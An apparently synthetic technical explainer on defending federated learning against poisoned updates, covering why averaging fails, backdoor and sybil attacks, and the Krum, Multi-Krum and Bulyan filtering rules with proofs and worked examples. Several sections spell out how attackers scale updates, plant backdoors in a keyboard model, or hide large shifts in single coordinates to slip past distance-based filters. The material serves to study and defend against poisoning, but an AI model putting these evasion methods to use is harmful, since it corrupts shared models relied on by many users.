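# Multi-Krum, Bulyan, FoolsGold and DRACO: filtering poisoned updates in federated learning, and the conflict with participants' privacy

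## What can one malicious participant do to federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that belongs to many owners and stays with them. Each participant, or client, uses its own data to compute a proposed change to the shared model, called an update. It sends only the update to a central server, which combines the updates of many clients into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind. What people type on their phones is the best training data for a keyboard model, but it includes passwords and private messages, so a company has good reason not to copy it into its data centre.

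The method has spread far beyond that first use. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists next-word prediction and smart replies on Android, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, models that hospitals train on their separate medical records, and fraud detectors that banks train on theirs. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a federation of organisations, such as hospitals, typically has 2 to 100 clients, all of which can take part in every round. A phone deployment draws on a million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

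### One round of training

A model is a list of d numbers, its weights. The larger digit-recognition network in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had about 1.66 million weights. In each round, the server picks a set of clients; a phone might be eligible only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. These clients download the current weights and a training program, which they run on their own data. The program usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the model's error on that batch), and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Each client sends back an update, which is either a gradient or the difference between its final and starting weights. The server combines the updates, changes the shared model accordingly, and starts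 again with a new set of clients.

The aggregation rule is the function that combines $n$ updates into one change to the model. McMahan and colleagues proposed FedAvg, a weighted average in which client $i$'s update gets weight $m_i/m$, where $m_i$ is the client's number of training examples and $m$ is the total for all clients in the round. FedAvg remains the most widely used rule, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a 2025 survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues.

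The procedure does not check how a client produced its update. The server cannot redo the client's calculation, because federated learning is designed to keep the client's data from the server. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) point out in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that a client can also inflate its weight $m_i/m$ by cloning its own data set.

Google has recently moved its Android keyboard, Gboard, to a different design. Daly and colleagues describe the new system, in which phones upload encrypted training data once and training runs on servers inside trusted execution environments. These are processors that hide their contents from the machine's operator and can prove which program they are running. A malicious phone can still upload bad data, but it can no longer choose its update freely. Everything that follows assumes the classic round, in which a malicious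 phone can send any update it likes.

### Why averaging fails

In distributed computing, a component that may behave arbitrarily is called Byzantine, whether the cause is malice or accident. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) includes components that misbehave after a temporary malfunction, and *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs and biased local data as causes alongside deliberate attacks. A Byzantine client may therefore send any vector of d numbers. The usual notation has n clients, of which up to f are Byzantine.

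One is enough to defeat averaging. In the preprint of the same work, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard and colleagues proved this for workers in a distributed training system, and the algebra is the same for clients. Suppose the server receives vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ and computes a linear combination of them,

$$F(V_1,\dots,V_n) = \lambda_1 V_1 + \lambda_2 V_2 + \dots + \lambda_n V_n,$$

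where the weights $\lambda_i$ are fixed numbers other than zero. Let client n be Byzantine, and let U be any vector it likes. It sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \lambda_1 V_1 - \dots - \lambda_{n-1} V_{n-1}\right).$$

Multiply by $\lambda_n$ and add the other terms. Every honest contribution cancels, and F = U. That is the whole proof.

The result covers the plain average, where every $\lambda_i$ is 1/n, as well as FedAvg and any other scheme in which the server decides in advance to give some clients more weight than others, as long as no weight is zero. Setting the attacker's weight to zero would work, but, as Blanchard and colleagues remark, the server would first need a way to identify the attacker. So a rule that withstands even one Byzantine client has to make each update's influence depend on the updates themselves.

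Suppose five clients are training a model with a single weight, and their updates are 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1 and −10. The four honest updates average 1, but the malicious −10 brings the average of all five down to −1.2. The weight therefore falls by more than it would have risen without the malicious client.

The honest updates sum to 4, so by the formula above, the attacker can produce any average U by sending 5U − 4. Sending −4 makes the average zero, which stops training, and sending −5,004 makes it −1,000. The attack works with any number of honest clients, but the attacker must send a larger update as their number grows. With 99 honest clients whose updates average 1, the attacker must send −219 instead of −10 to bring the average down to −1.2.

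The proof assumes that the attacker knows what everyone else is sending. Blanchard and colleagues deliberately give their Byzantine workers this knowledge, because a guarantee that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against less informed ones. A real client can't normally see the other clients' updates, but it can still do damage without them. Suppose the fifth client above guesses that the others will all send zero and submits −6, aiming for an average of −1.2. The average is instead −0.4, which misses the target but still moves the model backwards. Late in training, when the model has nearly settled, honest updates are small or mostly cancel out, so the attacker misses by less.

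A server that can read the five numbers can easily spot and discard −10, which is far from the median of 1. The real problem is harder because an update is a vector with perhaps millions of entries, and the attacker can use a subtler attack. Avent and colleagues note that a Byzantine client with knowledge of the model or of the honest updates may be able to match the honest updates' typical size and spread, which makes its own update hard to pick out.

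### Breaking the model, or planting an error in it

Sending harmful updates is called poisoning, and it can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse in general or to keep it from converging, as in the five-number example. A targeted attack aims to cause one particular error without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. If a specific trigger in the input sets off the error, the attack is called a backdoor. Avent and colleagues caution that the categories overlap, since an attack on a feature that appears in every input is in effect untargeted.

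Backdoors are more insidious, because an operator who watches the model's overall accuracy sees nothing wrong. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that they are easy to plant. Its examples include an image classifier that labels every purple car a bird, and a keyboard model that completes a certain sentence with a word the attacker chose. These backdoors work on unaltered inputs, so any ordinary photo of a purple car triggers the first one.

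Their method, model replacement, exploits the weakness described by the lemma above. The attacker trains a model that does the main task well and contains the backdoor, then scales up its update so that averaging replaces the shared model with the attacker's. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and on Reddit posts, one attacker selected for a single round brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. Testing a single round makes sense for phones, because a server that samples a few thousand devices out of hundreds of millions may never pick the same one twice. Later honest training tends to gradually remove a backdoor, but an attacker controlling fewer than 1% of the participants could maintain it without reducing accuracy on the main task.

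An attacker who controls the update can do more harm than one who controls only the data. A client can also poison the model by running the training program faithfully on corrupted data, for instance with the labels of one class switched to another. Avent and colleagues treat this data poisoning as a special case of sending bad updates, and probably a weaker one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared the two on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. Eight compromised participants were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy when they manipulated their updates, compared with 400 when they only poisoned their data.

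Avent and colleagues also write that an adversary who controls a single client may be insignificant among phones but have an enormous impact in a federation of organisations. That seems right only if the size of each update is limited. Under plain averaging with no limit, the lemma applies equally to five thousand phones and five hospitals.

### Many fake clients, and honest clients who look odd

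If the server caps or rejects oversized updates, an attacker can compensate by sending more updates through sybils, which are fake clients under one attacker's control. In an open system of phones, extra accounts may cost very little. Fung and colleagues tested how many sybils an attack needs. They trained a simple handwritten-digit classifier for 3,000 rounds with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit. Then they added sybils whose data consisted of 1s labeled as 7s. The sybils followed the training procedure on this mislabeled data and didn't inflate their updates.

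With one sybil, the final model misclassified 35.9% of the 1s in the test set as 7s. With two, it misclassified 96.2% of them as 7s, and accuracy on the digit 1 fell from 96.5% to zero. Accuracy on the other nine digits barely changed, from 90.2% to 88.8%. The attack worked because only one honest client held correctly labelled 1s, so the two sybils outnumbered it. This set-up favours the attacker, since only one honest client holds each digit. In a large federation where thousands of clients hold 1s, the attacker would need correspondingly more sybils. But it only has to outweigh the clients with data on whatever it wants to corrupt, and there may be few of those for a rare word or an unusual illness.

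The same experiment shows why rejecting outliers is a risky defence. The honest client with the 1s was an outlier because no other honest client had similar data. Such uneven data, called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), is normal in federated learning. McMahan and colleagues included it in their definition of the problem, because one person's phone is not a representative sample of everyone's phones and some people use theirs far more than others. Updates therefore differ even when every client is honest, and Avent and colleagues warn that a server which discards updates far from the middle may be discarding unusual users.

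### Four replacements for the average

Multi-Krum extends the Krum rule from Blanchard and colleagues. It scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbours and averages the updates with the best scores. Bulyan, from *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, uses a rule such as Krum to select a group of updates, then averages only the values nearest the median for each coordinate separately. FoolsGold, by Fung and colleagues, reduces the influence of clients whose updates keep pointing in nearly the same direction, assuming that sybils, unlike honest clients, share a goal. DRACO, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), gives the same examples to several machines and compares their answers, so the server can recover the exact sum of gradients it would have had without an attack.

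Of these defences, only FoolsGold was designed for federated learning. Krum, Bulyan and DRACO were designed for distributed training, in which a trusted server coordinates many worker machines. Fung and colleagues describe Multi-Krum as a defence against adversaries in federated learning, but Blanchard and colleagues' proofs assume that workers draw their examples independently from one common source. An operator that owns all the data can easily arrange this by shuffling the data, but clients with uneven data don't satisfy the assumption. DRACO also requires the server to give the same examples to more than one worker, which a server that never holds the data can't do.

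All four rules also require clients to trust the server, because it must read each client's message and compare it with the others. This conflicts with secure aggregation, the standard protection for clients' privacy, which hides every message and shows the server only their sum. Fung and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when they assume that nothing hides the clients' updates from the server.

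## How does Multi-Krum choose which updates to keep?

To resist malicious clients, a server has to compare clients' updates with one another, and the simplest measure is the distance between them. Honest clients with similar data all estimate the same gradient, so their updates should lie fairly close together. Blanchard and colleagues considered keeping only the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, and rejected this rule because it stops one attacker but not two who cooperate.

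For any point U, the sum of its squared distances to n updates equals n times its squared distance to their average, plus a constant that doesn't depend on U. So a rule that picks the update with the smallest sum always picks the one nearest the average, and attackers can move the average. This doesn't help a lone attacker, because a far-off update drags the average only a fraction 1/n of the way towards itself and is still the farthest update from it. But if there are two attackers, one can send an extreme update that moves the average a long way, and the other can send the new average, which the rule then picks.

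Suppose there are seven clients. The five honest ones send updates of 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1.1. One attacker sends −65 and the other sends −10, which is the average of all seven updates.

| Update | Squared distances to all six others, summed | Squared distances to the three nearest, summed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4,461.7 | 0.03 |
| 1 (three clients) | 4,477.0 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 4,492.5 | 0.03 |
| −10 | 3,630.0 | 360.8 |
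| −65 | 24,805.0 | 11,723.8 |

In the middle column −10 wins, although five of the seven clients sent something close to 1. The attackers could have made any other number b win by having the first send 6b − 5 and the second send b. The right-hand column shows Krum's score, which is best for the three clients that sent 1.

### Krum counts only the nearest neighbours

Krum takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. The operator first fixes f, the number of Byzantine clients to tolerate. In each round the server then does the following:

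1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update $V_i$, it finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it.
3. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours. This is the update's score, $s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$, where $i \to j$ means that $V_j$ is one of the neighbours of $V_i$.
4. It outputs the update with the lowest score, unchanged. If several updates tie, it takes the one from the client with the smallest identifier.

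In the example, n is 7 and f is 2, so each update has three neighbours. The extreme update −65 no longer affects the other updates' scores, because it isn't among the three nearest neighbours of any of them.

The proof depends on the choice of n − f − 2 neighbours. Each update has n − 1 others, so counting only the nearest n − f − 2 leaves out f + 1. At most f of those can be Byzantine, so an honest update's score always leaves out at least one other honest update. Any Byzantine neighbour that is counted must be at least as close as that honest one. Attackers therefore can't push an honest update's score above what the spread of the honest updates would allow.

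Suppose Krum selects a Byzantine update. Its score is no higher than any honest update's, and at least n − 2f − 2 of its neighbours are honest. If that number is at least one, the selected update must lie near honest updates. Krum therefore requires n ≥ 2f + 3, so five clients can tolerate one attacker, seven can tolerate two, and a hundred can tolerate 48. Krum can still pick a malicious update, but only one that is about as close to the honest updates as they are to each other, up to a factor that depends on n and f.

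Multi-Krum spends most of its computation on the distances between updates. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each takes about d steps, so the work grows as n²d. Sorting the distances adds a term in n² log n, which is negligible when d is large. With 100 clients and the 1.66-million-weight digit network mentioned earlier, each round requires 4,950 distances and about 8 billion subtractions, compared with 166 million additions for a plain average. Blanchard and colleagues also considered examining every group of n − f updates and keeping the most compact one. This resists far-off updates well, but with 100 clients and f = 20 there are more than $10^{20}$ groups to examine.

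### Keeping m updates instead of one

Krum throws away all but one update, which is a waste when most clients are honest. Multi-Krum computes the same scores, keeps the m updates with the lowest ones, and averages them:

$$F(V_1,\dots,V_n) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in M} V_i,$$

where M is the set of the m lowest-scoring updates. Setting m = 1 gives Krum, and m = n gives the plain average.

With f = 1, each of the five updates from the introduction (0.9, 1, 1, 1.1 and −10) is scored on its 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbours. Both 1s score 0.01, while 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02. The score of −10 is 10.9² + 11² = 239.81. With m = 4, Multi-Krum drops −10 and outputs 1.0, the average of the honest updates. With m = 5, it would average all five updates and output −1.2.

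The 2017 preprint describes a different procedure called m-Krum. The server runs Krum, sets the winner aside, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has m winners to average. Since the number of updates shrinks each time, so does the number of neighbours. In the five-number example, three updates remain after two winners are removed. Each then has 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours, so every score is zero and −10 ties with the rest. Blanchard and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring n − m > 2f + 2. They also point out that iterating multiplies the computation by m, and suggest scoring once and taking the best m as an alternative. People now call this alternative Multi-Krum, but the preprint left its resilience as an open problem.

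### Krum's guarantee and the noise condition

What should a server want from such a rule? It can't expect to recover the honest average exactly, since some malicious updates look like honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues ask for less. They model the honest updates as independent random vectors with the same distribution as a vector G, whose mean is the true gradient g, and they allow the Byzantine updates to depend on the honest ones in any way. A rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for some angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, if two things hold whichever f positions the attackers occupy. The first is

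$$\langle \mathbb{E}F, g\rangle \;\geq\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\lVert g\rVert^2 \;>\; 0,$$

which means that the average output points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, so that small steps against it tend to reduce the model's error. The second is a limit on size. The second, third and fourth moments of the output's length must stay below a linear combination of products of the moments of an honest update. Otherwise an attacker could leave the average direction intact and still wreck training with an occasional enormous step.

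Krum meets this definition if n ≥ 2f + 3 and the honest updates aren't too noisy. Write $d\sigma^2$ for the expected squared distance between an honest update and g. Then $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical error of a single honest update, and the condition is

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g\rVert, \qquad \eta(n,f)^2 = 2(n-f) + \frac{2f\,\big(k + f(k+1)\big)}{k-f},$$

where k = n − f − 2 is the number of neighbours that Krum counts for each update.

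The angle follows from $\sin\alpha = \eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma/\lVert g\rVert$, so more noise means a wider angle. For n = 10 and f = 2, k is 6, the fraction is 80/4 = 20, and η = √(16 + 20) = 6, so the true gradient has to be more than six times as long as the typical error of an honest update.

This condition is hard to meet. Clients can reduce the noise by computing each gradient on a larger batch, since averaging over b examples divides σ by √b. If the typical error in a single-example gradient is as large as the true gradient, ten clients with f = 2 need batches of more than 36 examples. Larger federations with the same proportion of attackers need larger batches, because η grows in proportion to n when f does. With 100 clients and f = 20, η is about 36 and the batch has to exceed roughly 1,300 examples.

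Part of this probably comes from a loose bound in the proof. Even with no attackers (f = 0), the formula gives η = √(2n), or about 4.5 for ten clients. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor would do.

The noise condition also limits what Krum's convergence theorem means. The theorem has the model's true gradient converge to zero, given a suitably smooth error function, step sizes that shrink at the usual rate, and the noise condition at every point the model might reach. But the true gradient vanishes at a minimum while the noise generally doesn't, so the condition fails somewhere along the way. Blanchard and colleagues therefore read their theorem more modestly. The model reaches a region where

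$$\lVert \nabla Q\rVert \leq \eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma,$$

with Q the error being minimised, and inside that region Byzantine clients can use the noise to bias the server's choice. They call the landscape there "almost flat". With η = 6 the guarantee runs out while the gradient may still be six times the typical honest error, and with η = 36 "almost flat" is a generous description.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) write in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* that real training often violates such assumptions of vanishing noise, and they link the violations to successful attacks.

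### Krum in practice

The conference version of the Krum paper added experiments on two small data sets, MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits) and spambase (4,601 e-mails to classify as spam or not). When a third of the workers were Byzantine, averaging failed, but the model still learned with Krum, even against attackers who knew the whole system (Blanchard and colleagues call them omniscient).

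In the published conference reviews, one reviewer of Blanchard and colleagues' paper pointed out that Krum lagged far behind simple averaging when there were no Byzantine workers, and argued that averaging would stay competitive at realistic failure rates. Krum does lag in that case, because it uses one worker's batch per round while averaging uses everyone's. But averaging stays competitive only when the failures are mild accidents, since a single malicious worker can ruin an average.

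Another reviewer questioned the set-up, in which honest workers computed gradients on batches of only three examples for no stated reason. A separate experiment on the cost of resilience compared errors at round 500, when even a worker using batches of 100 has processed only 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST. The reviewer also objected that the Multi-Krum experiment used m = n − f, which assumes the operator knows how many attackers there are.

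Every version of the rule requires the operator to choose f, the assumed maximum number of malicious participants. If f is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too large, the server discards honest updates in every round. The operator of a hospital federation could reasonably assume that at most two of ten members are compromised. In an open system of phones, where an attacker can create accounts, it is much less clear how to choose f.

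Two years later, in *AGGREGATHOR*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Multi-Krum in a more realistic system. They built it into TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and trained a network of 1.75 million weights on CIFAR-10, using 19 workers and f = 4. Without any attack, ordinary TensorFlow reached half its final accuracy in 3 minutes and 9 seconds, and Multi-Krum took 19% longer. Their framework was 7% slower than TensorFlow even with plain averaging, so the rule itself accounts for less than two thirds of the delay. Scoring and averaging the updates took 27% of Multi-Krum's running time. That share should fall for larger, more complex models, whose gradients take longer to compute.

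They also tested training with one worker sending corrupted data. Ordinary TensorFlow diverged, while Multi-Krum learned about as well as TensorFlow does with no faulty worker. Their implementation also handles updates containing infinities or "not a number" entries, which a naive distance calculation can't rank and a real attacker would soon try.

### What has anyone proved about Multi-Krum?

People used Multi-Krum well before anyone had analysed it properly, and the several proofs that now exist establish different results. The earliest, in the preprint by Blanchard and colleagues, is a proof sketch for the iterated m-Krum. It gives (α, f)-Byzantine resilience for large enough n, under the same noise condition as Krum.

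The first attempt to prove a guarantee for the version of Multi-Krum that scores once came with AggregaThor. Damaskinos and colleagues note that the 2017 paper gave Multi-Krum no guarantee, and they set out their own in a separate appendix, *Supplementary proofs*. It states that for n ≥ 2f + 3 and any m up to n − f − 2, Multi-Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient under a noise condition like Krum's, and that the model's gradient converges to zero in the same sense. They argue that each selected update lies, on average, in a cone around the true gradient, and that an average of vectors in a cone stays in the cone.

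With m = n − f − 2, the derivation gives the same η as Krum, again 6 for n = 10 and f = 2. (The lemma as printed has a different denominator, which would make η slightly smaller.) So the theorem allows the server to keep more updates, but its bound doesn't reflect the noise that averaging removes. Keeping more updates makes training faster. Without attackers, the error from averaging m gradients shrinks as 1/√m, and the appendix estimates Multi-Krum's speed at about √(m/n) times that of plain averaging. With 19 workers and f = 4, m can be 13, which gives 0.83, compared with 0.23 for Krum.

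One step in this proof assumes that the worst of the m selected updates scores no higher than every honest update. This is true of Krum's single winner but not of the update in m-th place, which is only guaranteed to score no higher than the updates left out. At least two of those are honest when m ≤ n − f − 2, so the argument can probably be repaired, perhaps with a larger constant.

Farhadkhani and colleagues took a different approach that does without the noise condition. They slightly changed the rule, calling it Multi-Krum*, so that each update has n − f − 1 neighbours instead of n − f − 2. This raises the tolerance to any f below n/2. Their Proposition 6 covers every m up to n − f, and bounds the distance between the output and the average of the honest updates by

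$$\lambda \cdot \max_{i,j \text{ honest}} \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert, \qquad \lambda = \left(1+\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}\right)\min\left\{1, \frac{n-m}{n-f}\right\}.$$

The maximum is the diameter of the honest group, the distance between its two most distant members. The bound holds for any set of vectors, however the honest ones arise. Averaging more updates tightens the bound. For n = 10 and f = 2, λ is 2.15 when m = 1 and only 0.54 when m = 8. Exhaustively searching for the most compact group gives a λ of 0.5 but takes too much computation for large systems, and no rule can get below 0.25.

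A bound in terms of the diameter is useful only if the diameter is small. To shrink it, Farhadkhani and colleagues have each honest worker send its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, instead of the latest gradient alone. The honest momentums move closer together as training goes on, and the expected squared gradient provably goes to zero as the number of steps grows, for any f < n/2, with ordinary bounded noise. The proof still requires honest workers to share one data distribution. Momentum also needs participants that return round after round, which suits a group of hospitals better than phones that may take part only once.

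### How far from the honest average can the result be?

The diameter depends on the two most extreme honest updates, which makes it a crude measure of spread. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use the variance instead. They define the robustness coefficient of a rule F as

$$\kappa^\star(F) = \sup_{x_1,\dots,x_n,\;S} \frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2},$$

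where S ranges over all groups of n − f updates and $\bar{x}_S$ is the group's average. The server doesn't know who is honest, so any group of that size could be the honest one, and the coefficient is the worst case over all of them. The numerator is the squared error of the rule, and the denominator is the spread of the honest updates. A coefficient of 4 therefore means that the output can be up to twice as far from the honest average as a typical honest update is. The case in which all honest updates are identical doesn't count, because any sensible rule returns the common value there.

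No rule can bring the coefficient below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for n = 10 and f = 2. To see why, suppose that eight clients send 0 and two send 1. If the eight are the honest ones, the output has to be 0, since they all agree. But the honest clients could instead be six of those sending 0 and the two sending 1. Their average is then 0.25 and their variance 0.1875, so an output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance.

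For Multi-Krum with m up to n − f, Bareilles and colleagues prove the upper bound

$$\kappa^\star_m \leq \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(\sqrt{2}+1)^2,\; \left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt{m}}+\frac{f}{m}\right)^2\right\}.$$

The first term in the minimum is the bound for Krum and doesn't depend on m. The second falls as m grows. It becomes the smaller of the two at about m = 0.17n when attackers are a tiny fraction of the clients, and at m = 5 when n = 10 and f = 2.

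The paper also gives lower bounds, found by constructing bad cases. For Multi-Krum with m = n − f and n > 3f, the bound is 4f/(n − 2f). For n = 10 and f = 2, the bad case has two updates at −1, six at 0, and two just below +1. The two near +1 have slightly lower scores than the two at −1, so Multi-Krum keeps them along with the zeros and outputs about 0.25. If the two near +1 are Byzantine, the honest average is −0.25. The squared error is then 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875, which gives a ratio of 1.33, matching the bound. The attackers' values are no more extreme than those of two honest clients.

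| Rule, with n = 10 and f = 2 | Coefficient is at least | Coefficient is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |

The 2022 bound already implies that Multi-Krum* is robust in the sense used by Bareilles and colleagues, who define robustness as having a finite coefficient. Their claim to have the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust is therefore too strong, because their score uses the n − f nearest points including the update itself, and so counts the same n − f − 1 neighbours as Multi-Krum*. If two honest updates lie a distance D apart, the honest variance is at least D²/(2(n − f)), so a bound of λ times the diameter implies a coefficient of at most 2(n − f)λ². For n = 10, f = 2 and m = 8, this is 4.6, only slightly worse than the 2026 figure of 4.4.

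The new bound is much tighter for large groups. With 100 clients, f = 20 and m = 80, it is still 4.4, while the converted 2022 bound is 46. Unlike AggregaThor's theorem, it doesn't require identically distributed updates or a limit on the noise. It also holds for m up to n − f, the value used in the five-number example, while AggregaThor's proof only covers m up to 2 in that example.

No one has proved that Multi-Krum is more robust than Krum in the worst case. The upper bound on its coefficient is lower, but the two ranges in the table overlap, and Krum's true coefficient could be anywhere from 1.0 to 7.8. The evidence for preferring Multi-Krum comes more from experiments. Bareilles and colleagues cite several comparisons, including those in the original Krum paper, in which Multi-Krum resisted attacks better and trained faster.

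## Why does Bulyan add a second filter for each coordinate?

Krum and Multi-Krum score an update by its distance from other updates, which combines the differences on perhaps a million coordinates into one number. Two updates can be 14 units apart because they differ slightly on every coordinate or enormously on one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* showed that an attacker can exploit this, because honest updates differ slightly from one another on every coordinate, and a malicious update that differs enormously on one can look just as close.

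### One bad coordinate in a million

Suppose a model has d = 1,000,000 weights and honest updates vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each coordinate. The squared distance between an honest update and the average is then about 1,000,000 × 0.01² = 100. Two honest updates vary independently, so the squared distance between them is about 200, and the distance is about 14.1.

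The attacker sends the honest average with 10 added to a single coordinate. This update's squared distance from any honest update is about 200, with 100 coming from the honest update's scatter and 10² = 100 from the shift. The malicious update is therefore no further from the honest ones than they are from each other, even though one of its coordinates is off by a thousand times the normal spread. The shift an attacker can hide this way grows with the square root of d, so it would be 100 for a model with 100 million weights and the same spread.

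Attackers who cooperate can cause a larger shift by all sending the same update, because Krum scores an update by its distance to its nearest neighbours and identical copies are at distance zero. With n = 2f + 3, the fewest clients Krum allows, each update has f + 1 neighbours. For a malicious update, f − 1 of these are copies of itself, so only two honest neighbours add to its score. The possible shift then grows by a factor of about √f. With 18 attackers among 39 clients, the shift in the example could be about 42. Multi-Krum's averaging hardly helps in this case, because if the server keeps 19 updates and 18 are the attackers' copies, nearly the whole shift remains in the average.

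This attack is consistent with Krum's convergence theorem, which guarantees only that the true gradient shrinks towards zero. A neural network's error has many flat regions, where the gradient is near zero, and some of them correspond to useless models. By pushing a weight far outside its usual range, the attacker can steer training into one of these regions, where it settles. Damaskinos and colleagues therefore call Krum's guarantee weak Byzantine resilience, and reserve "strong" for rules that also keep every coordinate within about 1/√d of an honest update's value. The robustness coefficient doesn't reveal the problem either, because it also measures overall distance. In the example, the squared error and the honest variance are both 100, so their ratio is an unremarkable 1.

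In the attack by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, the attacker reads all the honest updates and estimates the largest shift that the rule would still accept. They add that the attacker may not need to read the updates, since it can estimate the honest average from its own data. Their later paper, *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (2019), suggests that weak resilience may be enough against attackers with ordinary resources. It estimates that finding the most harmful acceptable vector to a precision of 10⁻⁹, with 100 workers and a billion weights, takes about 10²⁰ operations per step. But an attacker has little need for such precision, because a shift of 9 does almost as much damage as a shift of 10, and the arithmetic above gives the approximate limit at once.

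Changing how the server measures distance doesn't solve the problem either. Measuring the largest difference on any one coordinate would expose a single huge shift, but the attacker could then shift every coordinate by a moderate amount without appearing any further away. In a test on MNIST, this variant made every distance-based rule that El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault tried produce useless models for at least 1,000 rounds.

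### Bulyan's two stages

Bulyan adds a check on each coordinate after the check on overall distance. Its name comes from Julian, count of Ceuta, a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. Bareilles and colleagues class it as a meta-aggregation rule, meaning that it is built around another rule. The base rule can be any Byzantine-resilient rule that relies on distances, and it is usually Krum. In each round the server does the following:

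1. It runs Krum on all n updates, sets the winner aside, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has selected θ = n − 2f of them.
2. For each coordinate separately, it finds the median of the θ selected values and averages the β = θ − 2f = n − 4f values closest to that median.

Suppose seven clients train the same million-weight model with f = 1, so that θ = 5 and β = 3. The attacker sends the average of the six honest updates with 10 added to the first coordinate. Its squared distance from each honest update is about 183, slightly less than the 200 between two honest ones, because the average already contains a sixth of each honest update. Krum scores each update on its four nearest neighbours, so the attacker's update scores about 733 and the honest ones about 783. The attacker's update has the lowest score, so the first pass selects it, and Krum on its own would output it.

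Bulyan instead keeps the attacker's update as one candidate and selects four more, all honest. Suppose the honest values on the first coordinate are −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the attacker's is 10. The median of the five is 0.01, the three values closest to it are 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the server outputs their average, 0.01. On the other 999,999 coordinates, the attacker sent the honest average, which does no harm.

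### Why Bulyan needs 4f + 3 clients

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, which is the sum of what its two stages require. The second stage needs at least 2f + 1 selected updates, because the median of a coordinate is trustworthy only if most of the selected values are honest. The first stage selects them with repeated passes of Krum, which needs at least 2f + 3 updates to choose from, even in its last pass. This leaves at least 2f + 2 updates unselected after the last pick, and adding the 2f + 1 selected updates gives 4f + 3.

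The published algorithm doesn't quite follow this count. If the server selects n − 2f updates one at a time, only 2f + 1 remain for the last pass, two fewer than Krum needs. With seven clients and f = 1, the last pass compares only three updates, whose scores tie at zero as in the earlier iterated Krum example. *LiBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) therefore stops after n − 2f − 2 selections, and *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines Bulyan with the same number. For seven clients this leaves three selected updates and β = 1, so the server outputs the median of each coordinate.

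The requirement limits how many attackers Bulyan can tolerate. With a hundred clients, Bulyan can tolerate only 24 attackers, half as many as Krum. In a federation of ten hospitals, it can tolerate one instead of three, and with fewer than seven clients it can't tolerate any. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that small groups of clients may not meet the requirement.

### How far can an attacker still move one coordinate?

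El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault write σ for the typical error of a whole honest update, which is 10 in the example. They prove that the expected difference between Bulyan's output and any honest update is of order σ/√d on every coordinate, or about 0.01 in the example. The argument has three steps:

1. At most f of the selected updates are malicious and more than f are honest, so the median of each coordinate lies between two honest values.
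2. The server discards the 2f values furthest from the median. At most f of those are malicious, so at least one is honest. Every value that the server keeps is at least as close to the median as that honest value.
3. Each kept value therefore lies near the range of the honest values on that coordinate. If the noise is spread evenly over the d coordinates, this range is a small multiple of σ/√d.

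The second step of the published proof includes the stronger claim that every kept value lies between two honest ones, which is not always true. For example, if the five selected values are −2, −1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the server keeps 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the attacker may have sent 0.2. The bound still holds with a larger constant.

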